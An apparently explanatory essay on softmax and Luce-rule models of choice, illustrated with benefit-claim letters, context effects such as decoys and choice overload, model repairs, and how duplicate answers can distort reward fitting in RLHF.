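The letter multiplied the odds of claiming by about 8.7, which added 2.2 to the fitted utility of claiming. By the same rough formula, another £166 a week would add as much, so the fitted utility depends at least partly on what people know. A 2% response can also arise if 4% of people take in the letter and half of them act. In that case, the people who took it in were indifferent on average.

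The fitted utility may not measure a preference, even when the person knows exactly what is on offer. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, argue this for small gambles. People often refuse bets that are slightly better than fair, and economists usually infer that they dislike risk. Khaw and colleagues propose that people care only about their average winnings but have a blurred mental impression of the amounts. The best way to act on a blurred impression is biased, so a bet has to be better than fair for people to accept it half the time. In this model, the blur explains both why people's choices vary and why they look cautious.

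In Khaw and colleagues' experiment, and in another team's replication, the people whose choices varied most also tended to be the most cautious. Other researchers have found that people become more cautious about gambles when they have to keep something else in mind. A fixed dislike of risk would not explain either result. If Khaw and colleagues are right, the noise and the caution have the same cause, and an analyst who subtracts the noise and calls the rest a preference is wrong to separate them.

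Experiments on choices alone also cannot show whether people tend to choose what they want or the opposite. A utility of −3.9 with β = 1 gives a 2% response rate, and so does a utility of +3.9 with β = −1, which describes people who want the benefit but tend to choose against their own wishes. The second description is absurd for a benefit letter, but we can tell only from what we know about people, because both descriptions fit the response rate equally well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a general result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the one in which people choose against their wishes.

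The figure of −3.9 is still a useful summary of behaviour under particular conditions. If improving the letter adds one unit to the utility of acting, the model predicts that the response rate will rise from 2% to 5.3%, which the office can check by sending the new version.

### Ignored alarms

People also have to decide whether to act on warnings from machines. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorized deals, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its monitoring systems. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask how to judge a person who ignores such a warning, given that most alarms in fraud detection and intensive care turn out to need no response.

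In their model, the options are the actions available when the alarm sounds. The utility of each action is its expected payoff, given the probability of an emergency based on the alarm and everything else the person knows. They turn the utilities into probabilities with softmax, without a sensitivity parameter, and score an action by dividing its probability by that of the best action. If the only options are to ignore the alarm or respond, ignoring it scores 1 when that is the best choice and exp(u(ignore) − u(respond)) otherwise.

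Suppose checking an alarm costs 1 and missing a real fraud costs 10. If 5% of alarms are real, ignoring one costs 0.5 on average, which is less than checking, so a clerk who ignores it gets the full score. If 20% are real, ignoring one costs 2 on average, which is 1 more than checking, so the clerk's score falls to exp(−1), or 0.37.

Under the model, ignoring an unreliable alarm can be reasonable even when it ends badly. But the numbers depend on the unit of utility. If the bank counts the same costs in units a tenth of the size, the difference in the second case becomes 10 and the score drops from 0.37 to 0.00005, though the clerk did the same thing in the same situation. Estimating a sensitivity parameter from how often clerks respond to alarms would set the scale. Douer and Meyer justify softmax on the grounds that people do not switch completely from one action to another because of a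 tiny advantage, and that it is a common model of choice, but neither reason helps an investigator choose the unit.

### Boltzmann rationality and habit

AI researchers call softmax Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics, and use it mainly to infer what people want from their behavior. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, it is the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in machine learning. Researchers have applied it to actions, direct comparisons between options, and what people say.

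Its best-known use is in training chatbots. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The two answers are the options, and the utility of each is a score called a reward. A computer model learns to assign rewards that make the observed choices as likely as possible under softmax with β = 1. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards, and measure how often people, or another AI model, prefer its answers to a rival's.

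These comparisons usually have no inaction option, so the rewards show which answer people prefer but not whether they would use either. When an AI assistant suggests code to a programmer, she can also ignore it and keep typing. To predict whether she accepts it, a researcher needs data on choices where people could ignore the suggestion.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random. Real mistakes often go in a consistent direction. For example, people overestimate small probabilities, and they respond differently to the same offer when it is worded as a loss. When softmax is fitted to choices that contain a consistent mistake, the mistake ends up in the estimate of the person's utilities. If it were fitted to the Pension Credit households that got no letter, the estimated utilities would imply that most of them do not want the money.

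Habit is one cause of consistent behaviour that researchers have built into the model, and they have done so in two ways that lead to very different forecasts. Zeng and colleagues describe the first. Suppose that a person would act with probability h out of habit, and that departing from her habitual probabilities is costly to her, by an amount that depends on how far she departs. If she makes the best trade-off between this cost and the utility of her options, then with a standard measure of the departure her odds of acting are

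h/(1 − h) × exp(β(u(act) − u(inaction))).

Taking logarithms turns habit into an added constant. Someone who habitually responds to 2% of letters has a constant of −3.9, so she responds to 2% even when responding is just as good as not responding.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do it the second way. In their model a person follows habit with probability ν, without looking at the utilities, and otherwise chooses by softmax:

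P(act) = ν × h + (1 − ν) / (1 + exp(−β(u(act) − u(inaction)))).

If her habit is to ignore letters, h is zero, and her chance of acting can never exceed 1 − ν. With ν = 0.96, she responds to 2% of letters when the two options are equally good, the same rate as in the first model. The table shows each model's predicted response rate as the offer improves, with β = 1.

| Rise in the utility of acting | Habit as a constant | Habit with probability 0.96 |
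|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 13% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 53% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 89% | 4.0% |

A good enough offer overcomes habit in the first model but hardly helps in the second, where the person does not consider the offer on 96% of occasions. An office that has measured only one response rate cannot tell which model is right, but it could find out by making some people a much better offer. If the response rate levels off far below 100%, a constant is the wrong way to represent habit.

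Heitzig and Potham say they want their model of human decisions to give an AI the right incentives, and they did not choose it for its fit to such data. They are designing an aim for future AI systems, which is to increase people's power to reach whatever goals they may have, and the system needs some forecast of what people will do with the options it gives them. The utility of an action is the person's estimate of her chance of reaching her goal, cautiously assuming that the AI does the least helpful thing it has not promised to avoid. They say they make this assumption because it rewards the AI for making commitments, not because it is realistic. The habit term allows for social norms. Because β can vary with the situation, the AI has a reason to bring about situations in which people decide well.

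### Inferring desires from actions

We all sometimes infer people's reasons from their actions. If Alice walks past two food trucks to reach a third, we conclude that she likes the food there. Inverse planning is a theory of how people make such inferences. It holds that observers have a rough model of how people choose, in which actions with higher utility are more likely, and that they use this model to work out which desires and costs would make the observed action likely.

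Suppose an observer uses softmax with β = 1 to infer how strongly a woman wants something from whether she acts to get it. The observer thinks her desire is equally likely to be strong or weak. Getting the thing is worth 3 to her if her desire is strong and 1 if it is weak, minus 2 for the effort, and inaction is worth zero. She then acts with probability 73% if her desire is strong and 27% if it is weak. The observer therefore puts the chance that her desire is strong at 73% if she acts and 27% if she does nothing.

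Now suppose the effort costs 6. She acts with probability 4.7% if her desire is strong and 0.7% if it is weak. Acting is now better evidence of a strong desire, raising the chance that she has one from 50% to 88%. Doing nothing is almost no evidence either way, since it lowers that chance only to 49%. Similarly, if responding to a letter is hard, the silence of the 98% who do not respond is very weak evidence that they do not want what the letter offers.

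*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to situations in which acting may also be awkward. In its stories, two people can share a burrito by biting from the same one, find a knife to cut it, or give up some or all of the food. The utility of each option is the value of what they get, minus the physical effort and the discomfort. Discomfort is high when the action involves close contact and the two people are not close, so sharing bites is easy for a couple and awkward for colleagues.

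The three parts of the utility are alternative explanations for the same action. If two colleagues bite from one burrito, they may be closer than we thought, or very hungry, or unable to find a knife. If we learn that there was a knife on the table, effort no longer explains the sharing, so closeness or hunger becomes more likely.

Chen and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,554 people, who read stories of this kind and judged how much the characters wanted something, how hard it was to get, or how close they were. They predicted the judgements for each story by fitting the model to people's judgements of all the other stories. They also tested a version without discomfort and a version with only discomfort. They report that the full model captured people's judgements of desires, physical surroundings and relationships.

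The experiments test how observers interpret actions, so they are only indirect evidence about how people choose. Observers might share a mistaken theory of behaviour. For example, they might assume that a neighbour who never claimed a benefit had considered claiming it and decided not to.

An observer also has to guess what else the person could have done. Sharing a burrito suggests less about a relationship if the truck had only one left. In most earlier tests of inverse planning, the experimenters fixed the alternatives in advance. Chen and colleagues instead had a language model propose actions the characters might have taken and score each for how much it would satisfy them, how much effort it would take and how socially risky it would be. The inferences therefore depend partly on which alternatives the language model proposed.

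## When other options change the chance of acting

Suppose that claiming a benefit is exactly as good for a woman as doing nothing. If there is one way to claim, softmax gives her a 1/2 chance of claiming. If there are two equally good ways, all three options have the same weight, and her total chance of claiming rises to 2/3. With n ways, it is n/(n + 1).

Adding ways to act can reasonably raise the chance of acting if the ways differ, because someone who hates forms may be happy to phone. But softmax predicts the same rise when the ways are identical. Suppose 2% of people respond to a letter that prints a web address once. If each printed copy of the address counts as an option, softmax predicts that ten copies will raise the response rate to 17% and 49 copies will raise it to 50%. Together, n identical ways of acting have a utility log(n)/β higher than that of one alone.

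A sensible modeller would count the copies as one option. But most real options are neither identical nor entirely different, and softmax has no rule for when to merge them. The same problem arises with inaction. A woman who does not claim may have thrown the letter away, put it in a drawer or left it unopened. If the modeller lists these as three options instead of one, each as good as claiming, her chance of claiming falls from 1/2 to 1/4, although nothing about her or the letter has changed.

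The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out the problem in 1960, a year after Luce published his rule. In his example, which Rieskamp and colleagues retell, a music lover chooses between a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and one of the Debussy quartet. Say she picks Beethoven 60% of the time. The shop then adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under a different conductor. If she likes the two Beethoven recordings equally, we would expect her to pick each 30% of the time and still pick Debussy 40% of the time. Under the Luce rule, the weights are 60, 60 and 40, so Debussy's share drops to 25%.

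The expected pattern breaks IIA in a strong sense, because the odds between the first Beethoven recording and Debussy change enough to make Debussy the more popular of the two.

Transport researchers make the same point with buses. A traveller is equally likely to drive or to take a blue bus. If the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise the same, softmax predicts that she will drive only a third of the time. Multinomial logit was the standard model of travel choice, so the example worried economists and led to many of the repairs described below.

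### Similar, inferior and extreme options

Debreu's case is an extreme form of the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. Under IIA, it would have to take from every existing option in proportion to that option's share.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment that tested the effect in almost the form Debreu described, to find out whether softmax is a good model for robots that have to predict what people will do. Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group had two equally short paths, one to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group had the same two paths and two more on the right, of the same length and with the same number of turns. Given the first group's choices, softmax predicts that 23% of the second group will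 go left, but 41% did.

The second group had only 37 people, so the true figure could be from about 25% to 57%. That range only just excludes the softmax prediction, and it is too wide to show whether the extra paths drew a few people to the right or none at all.

An inferior option can have the opposite effect and help the option it resembles, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets, each described by two features. For example, one of two beers might be 80 cents cheaper and the other 20 points better on a quality scale. They then added a decoy, an option worse than one of the two (the target) but not clearly worse than the other (the competitor). A beer that costs as much as the cheap one and is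 10 points worse is a decoy for the cheap one. Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding them changed how people chose between the other two options. One car's share rose from 44% without a decoy to 66% with one.

When 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was much smaller. The targets' average share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier answers.

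The attraction effect violates both IIA and a weaker rule called regularity, which says that adding an option can never raise the share of an existing one. In 1977 Luce had described regularity as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. Every random utility model obeys it, however the noise is distributed or correlated, as long as adding an option doesn't change the noisy utilities of the existing ones. An option with the highest noisy utility of three also has the highest in any pair that includes it, so it must be chosen at least as often from the pair as from all three. The similarity effect is compatible with regularity because the existing options only lose share, but the attraction effect raises the share of one of them, so no such model can produce it.

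People can break regularity on purpose. Huber and colleagues cite a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu. If the restaurant adds a more expensive one, she may order the dish she used to rule out. She follows a consistent rule, but how she judges a dish depends on the rest of the menu.

Something like the diner's rule seems to be common. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that an option would gain share when a new one made it the middle of the range, and found that it tended to. This is called the compromise effect. In a well-known version with Minolta cameras, people split evenly between a cheap model and a better, more expensive one. When the experimenters added a third model that was better and more expensive still, 57% chose the middle one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the new one. The odds of choosing the middle camera over the cheapest rose from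 even to 2.6 to 1, which violates IIA. The result is not clear evidence against regularity, because the middle camera's share rose only from 50% to 57%, a change that could easily be due to chance in groups of about a hundred.

Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify. A decoy gives them a reason to choose the target, which is clearly better than the decoy, and a middle option is easy to defend because it isn't extreme. Consistent with this, both effects tended to be stronger among participants who expected to justify their decisions to others.

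### When more options lead to inaction

In all these experiments people had to pick something. For a letter, it matters more whether offering another way to act makes people more or less likely to act at all. Softmax and every other random utility model predict that adding an option can lower the share of people who do nothing but never raise it.

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested this in *Choice Under Conflict* (1992). They asked people to imagine they were thinking of buying a CD player and passed a shop with a one-day clearance sale. One group read that the shop had a popular Sony for $99, well below the list price. A second group read that it also had a top-of-the-range Aiwa for $169, also well below the list price. A third group read about the Sony and an ordinary Aiwa at its full price of $105. All three groups could also choose to wait and learn more about the models.

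| On offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony and a good Aiwa | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony and a poor Aiwa | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding a good second offer made people less likely to buy anything. The first row gives the Sony a weight of 66 and waiting a weight of 34. The good Aiwa was as popular as the Sony, so it should also have a weight of 66, and the Luce rule then predicts that 20% will wait. More than twice as many did. Any random utility model predicts at most 34%. The poor Aiwa, by contrast, acted as a decoy for the Sony and made people more willing to buy.

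Tversky and Shafir concluded that people put off a decision when the options conflict, meaning that each is better in some way and people can't easily settle which advantage matters more. The Sony is a bargain, but when the good Aiwa is also on offer, buying the Sony might be the wrong choice.

One can defend the random utility model by arguing that the second offer made waiting more valuable. Someone with two good offers to compare has more to gain from learning about them, and seeing two bargains may suggest that more will follow. If so, the utility of waiting differed between the two groups, and comparing them is not a fair test of regularity.

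A second experiment in the same paper is harder to explain this way. People who had filled in a questionnaire for $1.50 could exchange the money for a prize worth a little over $2. When the prize was a metal pen, 25% kept the money. When they could choose either the metal pen or a pair of plastic ones, 53% kept it. They had nothing to wait for, and $1.50 was worth the same to both groups. These choices were also real, whereas the CD player choices were hypothetical.

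Ravi Dhar reached similar conclusions in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997). People were more likely to choose nothing when the options were close in attractiveness than when one was clearly better. Adding an attractive option could make them more likely to choose nothing, and adding an inferior one could make them less likely to. Under softmax, two options affect the chance of acting only through the sum of their weights, so improving either one always raises that chance, even if it narrows the gap between them.

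The finding matters to anyone who writes letters asking people to do something, but it is less clear how far it applies to such letters. Two ways of claiming a benefit lead to the same money, so choosing the wrong one does little harm, and people may feel hardly any conflict. A letter that invites a pensioner to pick one of two savings schemes is closer to the choice between CD players. The experiments suggest offering one option, or making one of them clearly better. An office can test this by sending some people a letter with one option and others a letter with two. The problem would never appear in the star designs described earlier, because each letter asks for a single action.

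If two good options can put people off, a large number might do so even more. This idea, called choice overload, became famous through an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. The larger display drew 60% of those passing, compared with 40% for the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

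Suppose the jams were all about equally appealing. The six together had a weight of 30 against 70 for buying nothing, so 24 would have a weight of 120, and softmax predicts that 63% would buy. The larger display may have attracted more people who were merely curious, but even among everyone who passed, about 12% bought a jam when there were 6 and under 2% when there were 24.

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), by Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd, combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of having more options was almost exactly zero, but results varied widely. Some experiments found overload, and others found that people did better with more choice.

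Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman came to a different conclusion in *Choice overload* (2015), which combined 99 observations from about 7,000 people. They argued that an average over all experiments is misleading because the effect depends on four factors: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the task is, how uncertain people are about what they want, and what they are trying to achieve. When they accounted for these, they found a significant overload effect.

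Both analyses allow that more options help in some settings and harm in others, but they differ over whether anyone can predict which settings will do which. Chernev and colleagues' four factors are plausible, and they fit the work on deferral, where the main explanation is uncertainty about what one wants. But the factors come from the same literature they are meant to explain, so predicting the results of new experiments would be a stronger test.

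An average of zero doesn't support softmax either. If adding options had no effect on whether people choose, that would contradict n/(n + 1), which rises with n, unless the extra options were poor or nearly identical to those already there. The averages also combine experiments that measured whether people chose anything with others that measured how satisfied people were with their choice, and softmax doesn't predict satisfaction.

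### How fragile the effects are

The strongest doubts about context effects concern attraction. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) noted that nearly all the experiments had described each option with a pair of numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. They ran 19 studies in which people could see or taste at least some of what they were choosing, and found no attraction effect in any of them. In one, people tried cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tried grape at half strength. As a decoy, the watery grape should have raised the normal grape's share, but that share fell from 53% to 39%.

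Frederick and colleagues then varied only how they presented the information. In a choice between a safe and a risky gamble, a decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28% when the chances of winning appeared as percentages. When the chances appeared as shaded parts of a wheel, the decoy made almost no difference (24% and 26%). The result was similar for televisions, where a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality appeared as a numerical rating. With photographs of the picture instead, the share fell from 53% to 35%, although that fall did not recur in a repeat with about 4,000 web users.

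Some visual features may allow an attraction effect. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) distinguishes features that people can see as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, from those they cannot, such as its colour. A decoy can be visibly smaller than the target, but it makes little sense to call it less coloured.

*The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, a review by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, reports that all three effects depend on the setting. In one series of experiments, turning the table of options on its side changed all three. When each option had its own row, the attraction and compromise effects appeared and the similarity effect reversed. When each had its own column, the similarity effect appeared, the attraction effect nearly vanished and the compromise effect reversed. The attraction and compromise effects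 also grow when people have longer to decide, so a decoy may have little effect on someone who only glances at a letter. The similarity effect appears even when people have only a quarter of a second.

A much larger experiment has since strengthened the evidence for the attraction effect, at least for options described by numbers or simple graphs. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a journal accept their plan before they collected the data. Of their 2,293 participants, about 2,000 chose among three versions of everyday goods, such as paper towels, laptops and apartments. The 24 conditions varied the order of the options, the layout of the table, and whether participants saw numbers or bar graphs. The effect was statistically clear in 23 conditions and in the same direction in the other. On average, people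 chose the target 1.5 times as often as the competitor.

Bar graphs weakened the effect. Placing the competitor between the target and the decoy also weakened it, presumably because that made it harder to see which of the two was better. Changing the table's orientation made no difference, unlike in the earlier experiments.

Hasan and colleagues compared choices of the target and the competitor and left out choices of the decoy, so their main result tests IIA. It probably also counts against regularity. Each option served equally often as target and as competitor, so the target's average share without a decoy would be 50%. Odds of 1.5 to 1 give the target 60% of the choices between the two. If people also picked the decoy 5% to 10% of the time, as they did in earlier studies, the target's share of all choices was 54% to 57%, still above the 50% expected without a decoy.

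The effect seems to be small outside the laboratory. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They picked pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one better rated, and tested whether people favoured the one that was both cheaper and better than the average of the other wines on sale. People favoured that wine by roughly one percentage point, and frequent wine buyers showed much less of the effect. The researchers had to infer what was on the shelves from what other customers bought that day. They also did not control which shops stocked which wines, so differences between shops could explain some of such a small effect.

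This evidence is a good reason not to rely on decoys, but it gives little support to IIA, because a reversed effect violates IIA just as much as the original does. If the half-strength grape drink takes nearly all its share from the normal grape, it changes the odds between grape and cherry. IIA would be a safe assumption only if new options usually drew from all the others in proportion to their existing shares, and the fragility of any one effect doesn't show that they do. The fragility also makes forecasting harder, because a forecaster can expect the odds to change without knowing in which direction.

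### Repairs

The oldest repairs deal with similar options. Nested logit, which McFadden published in 1978, sorts the options into groups called nests and lets the random errors within a nest be correlated. A woman who overrates the trouble of claiming by telephone probably also overrates the trouble of claiming by form. Put all the ways of acting into one nest, with doing nothing outside it, and set β to 1. The nest as a whole then has the utility

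u(act) = λ × log(sum of exp(u(i)/λ) over all ways i of acting),

and the model applies softmax to this number and u(inaction). The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the errors are more alike. If there are n ways of acting and each is exactly as good as doing nothing, the chance of acting is

n^λ / (n^λ + 1).

When λ = 1, the chance of acting is n/(n + 1), as in softmax. As λ approaches 0, the chance approaches 1/2, however many copies there are. With ten ways of acting, it is 76% when λ = 0.5, compared with 91% under softmax. Putting the three paths on the right in one nest would reproduce the 41% who went left in Bobu and colleagues' experiment if λ were about 0.24, although a model with a free parameter can always fit a single number.

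IIA still holds within a nest, and the modeller has to decide beforehand which options belong together. Rieskamp and colleagues object that the choice of nests is often ad hoc and doesn't explain why similar options compete.

Mixed logit gets a similar result from differences between people. It assumes that each person follows softmax but that people give different weights to features such as price or effort. Suppose that half of a letter's recipients are keen, with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of claiming, and the other half are reluctant, with odds of 1 to 4. Overall, 50% claim. Adding a second, identical way of claiming doubles everyone's odds, which raises the rate from 80% to 89% among the keen and from 20% to 33% among the reluctant. The overall rate is then 61%, whereas softmax applied to the whole group predicts 67%. If the two halves had odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, the overall rate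 would rise only from 50% to about 51%.

In the example, each person's odds still double when the office prints the address twice, so mixed logit hides the problem with duplicates in the group's average without solving it for anyone in the group. McFadden and the economist Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that, under quite general conditions, a mixed logit can come as close as one likes to any random utility model. This flexibility can make it hard to say what such a model will predict about a new option before seeing the data.

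In Tversky's 1972 elimination-by-aspects model, a person thinks of one desirable aspect, with a probability proportional to its importance, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this with other aspects until one option remains.

Suppose a person can claim money by form or by telephone, or do nothing. In Tversky's model, let doing nothing have a weight of 4 for being effortless. Both ways of claiming bring money, which also has a weight of 4. The form leaves a written record, and a telephone call lets her ask questions, each with a weight of 1. If the form is the only way to claim, the weights are 5 for claiming and 4 for doing nothing, so she claims with probability 5/9, or 56%. With both ways available, the weights add up to 10. She thinks first of effort with probability 4/10, and then does nothing. Otherwise she claims, so her chance of claiming is 60%. Softmax with the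 same starting point would give weights of 5, 5 and 4, and a 71% chance. The second way of claiming adds little in Tversky's model because its main benefit, the money, was already available through the first.

LESS, the model that Bobu and colleagues propose, changes the softmax formula directly. It divides each option's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

weight of option i = exp(u(i)) / (sum of s(i, j) over all options j, including i itself).

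The similarity s(i, j) is 1 if the two options have the same features and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Each of n identical options then has its weight divided by n, so together they count as one. For the grid, Bobu and colleagues treated the three paths on the right as identical, so the model predicted that 47.5% would go left, the same share as in the first group. The observed share was 41%, which is closer to this prediction than to softmax's 23%. In simulations where the researchers knew what a person wanted, a robot using the model also inferred it from her movements more accurately than one using softmax.

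Unlike nested logit, LESS does not require the modeler to sort the options into groups, but the modeler still has to decide which features count and how close two options must be to count as similar. For Debreu's music lover, two recordings of the same symphony are nearly the same option, but they would not be for a collector who cares about who is conducting.

None of these models explains the attraction effect. LESS predicts the wrong direction, because the decoy is more similar to the target than to the competitor and so lowers the target's probability more. It gets the direction wrong for the compromise effect too, because the middle option has similar options on both sides. The table shows which effects each model can produce. Except for the LESS row, it follows Rieskamp and colleagues.

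| Model | Similarity | Compromise | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no | no | no |
| Nested logit | yes | yes | no |
| Mixed logit | yes | yes | no |
| Elimination by aspects | yes | no | no |
| LESS | yes | no | no |
| Decision field theory | yes | yes | yes |

Decision field theory, by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, drops the assumption that each option has its own utility. In the theory, a person's attention shifts between features, and her preference for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold. The options inhibit one another, most strongly when they are similar. The theory predicts that violations of regularity will increase as people deliberate longer, which several experiments have confirmed. It is much more complicated than softmax, and Rieskamp and colleagues suggest that mixed logit can be good enough when no option is obviously inferior to another.

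Deferral is the hardest case for the simpler repairs to explain. In nested logit, adding a way of acting always increases the utility of the nest, so it can only reduce inaction, and the other random utility models have the same limitation. A threshold model offers a more natural explanation. If two evenly matched options hold each other back, neither may reach the threshold before the person runs out of time or patience, so she leaves without choosing. A modeller who wants to keep softmax can instead let the utility of inaction depend on how closely the other options compete. That would fit the CD players, but it gives up the simplifying assumption that the utility of inaction doesn't depend on the other options.

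### Duplicates in learning from preferences

The duplicates problem also affects the rewards that developers infer with softmax when they train chatbots. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed that it can teach a chatbot to give the answers that most people like less. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.)

Their simplest example has the same structure as Debreu's. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. When people see one answer of each kind, 60% choose the popular kind, and softmax correctly gives it the higher reward. If they instead see two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the majority splits evenly, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. To fit these shares, softmax has to give the unpopular answer a higher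 reward than each popular answer, by log(4/3), or about 0.29. A chatbot trained to maximize reward would then give the answer that only 40% of people prefer.

The error gets worse as the chatbot produces a larger share of popular answers, because those answers then compete with one another more often. Xu and colleagues calculated that if 80% of a chatbot's answers are of the popular kind and people choose among four at a time, training favours the unpopular kind unless more than 66% of people prefer the popular one. With two answers at a time, the threshold is always 50%, so the usual method of comparing pairs avoids this error.

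They also tested this with real language models, asking whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 to add some information. GPT-4 also served as the judge, with instructions to prefer informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones otherwise. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred answer in about 70% of new cases. One trained on sets of four, three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, did so less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The experiment used a single question and no human judges, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

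Some training methods can go wrong even when people compare answers in pairs. These methods skip the separate reward and adjust the chatbot's probability of giving each answer until the ratio between any two matches people's choices. If there are 10 ways to word the popular answer and 100 ways to word the other, a chatbot trained this way gives the popular answer only 13% of the time, although 60% of people prefer it. Xu and colleagues suspect that this would push chatbots towards long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

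They left the design of better methods to others. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed one in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). They proved that the standard way of fitting rewards can give quite different results when someone adds near-copies of existing answers to the data, even if people only compare pairs. Their method gives each answer less weight in the fitting the more it resembles the others, much as LESS does with paths.

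Larger sets of answers do occur outside experiments. Xu and colleagues mention customer service, where a language model suggests several replies and a human agent either sends one or writes her own. Her choices can serve as training data. If three of four suggestions are nearly the same, softmax will undervalue their shared content. It will also give a wrong estimate of how good any suggestion is compared with writing her own reply, which is the equivalent here of ignoring the letter.

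## When the general level of value matters

Suppose the government sends every pensioner £300 towards winter fuel, whether or not she claims the weekly benefit in the letter. If utility is simply money, the payment raises the utilities of claiming and of doing nothing by the same amount, so softmax predicts that the same number of people will claim as before. This is an example of value invariance. As the earlier table of utilities showed, softmax's predictions don't change if the differences between utilities stay the same, whereas the
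plain Luce ratio's don't change if the proportions stay the same.

A fall in claims after the fuel payment would not refute softmax. Another £20 a week may mean less to someone who has just received £300, so the payment may have narrowed the gap in utility between claiming and not claiming. A fair test needs options whose values the researcher can measure separately, and whose difference or ratio stays fixed while both values rise.

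Value invariance concerns which option people choose. Softmax and the Luce rule don't predict how long people take to choose, but evidence accumulation models do. In the best known of these, the drift diffusion model, a person receives noisy impressions of two options, keeps a running total of the difference between them, and chooses when the total reaches a threshold. If the drift, which is the average rate at which the total grows, depends only on the difference in value, then adding the same amount to both values changes neither the choices nor the time they take. In a ratio version, the person divides each impression by the sum of the two before adding it to the total, and multiplying both values by the same number changes neither. An experiment on timing can refute either version without refuting softmax or the Luce rule.

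### Brighter patches, faster choices

Teodorescu, Moran and Usher (2015), in *Absolutely relative or relatively absolute*, tested both kinds of invariance with brightness, which a researcher can set exactly. Students saw two flickering grey patches and had to pick the brighter one as quickly and accurately as they could. The patches had one of three pairs of average brightness levels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (the screen's maximum). The table shows the results for seven students, who each made 1,200 choices.

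| Condition | Brightness | Correct choices | Average time when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4 and 0.3 | 86% | 0.95 s |
| Same difference | 0.6 and 0.5 | 77% | 0.87 s |
| Same ratio | 0.6 and 0.45 | 86% | 0.83 s |

The choices fit the ratio rule closely. If we raise Luce's weights to the power that gives 86% at baseline, the rule predicts 76% for the pair with the same difference and 86% for the pair with the same ratio. Softmax with screen brightness as utility predicts 86% and 94%. But softmax makes the same predictions as the ratio rule if utility is the logarithm of brightness, so the choices are evidence against using brightness itself as utility, not against softmax.

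The response times fit neither kind of invariance, because the students were faster with both of the brighter pairs. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with seven other students, where every trial began with a tenth of a second at baseline brightness in case a bright first flash had made people respond faster.

The response times also rule out a simple race, in which evidence for each patch builds up separately and the first to finish wins. The brighter patch was at 0.6 in both of the brighter conditions, and the other patch was at 0.5 or 0.45. The other patch should finish sooner at 0.5, so the race would end earlier on average. The students were slower at 0.5, which suggests that evidence for each patch slowed the build-up of evidence for the other.

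### Choosing between good things

The question of which of two patches is brighter has a right answer, and answering it doesn't require wanting either patch. Shevlin, Smith and colleagues instead studied choices between things of value in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity* (2022). In one experiment, 44 people chose between snacks, and in another, 50 people chose between abstract pictures. The participants first rated every item from 0 to 10, then chose between items from the same third of the scale. In a third experiment, 70 people learned how many points each of 12 colours was worth, then chose between blocks of coloured squares. The low, middle and high sets of colours differed only in average value.

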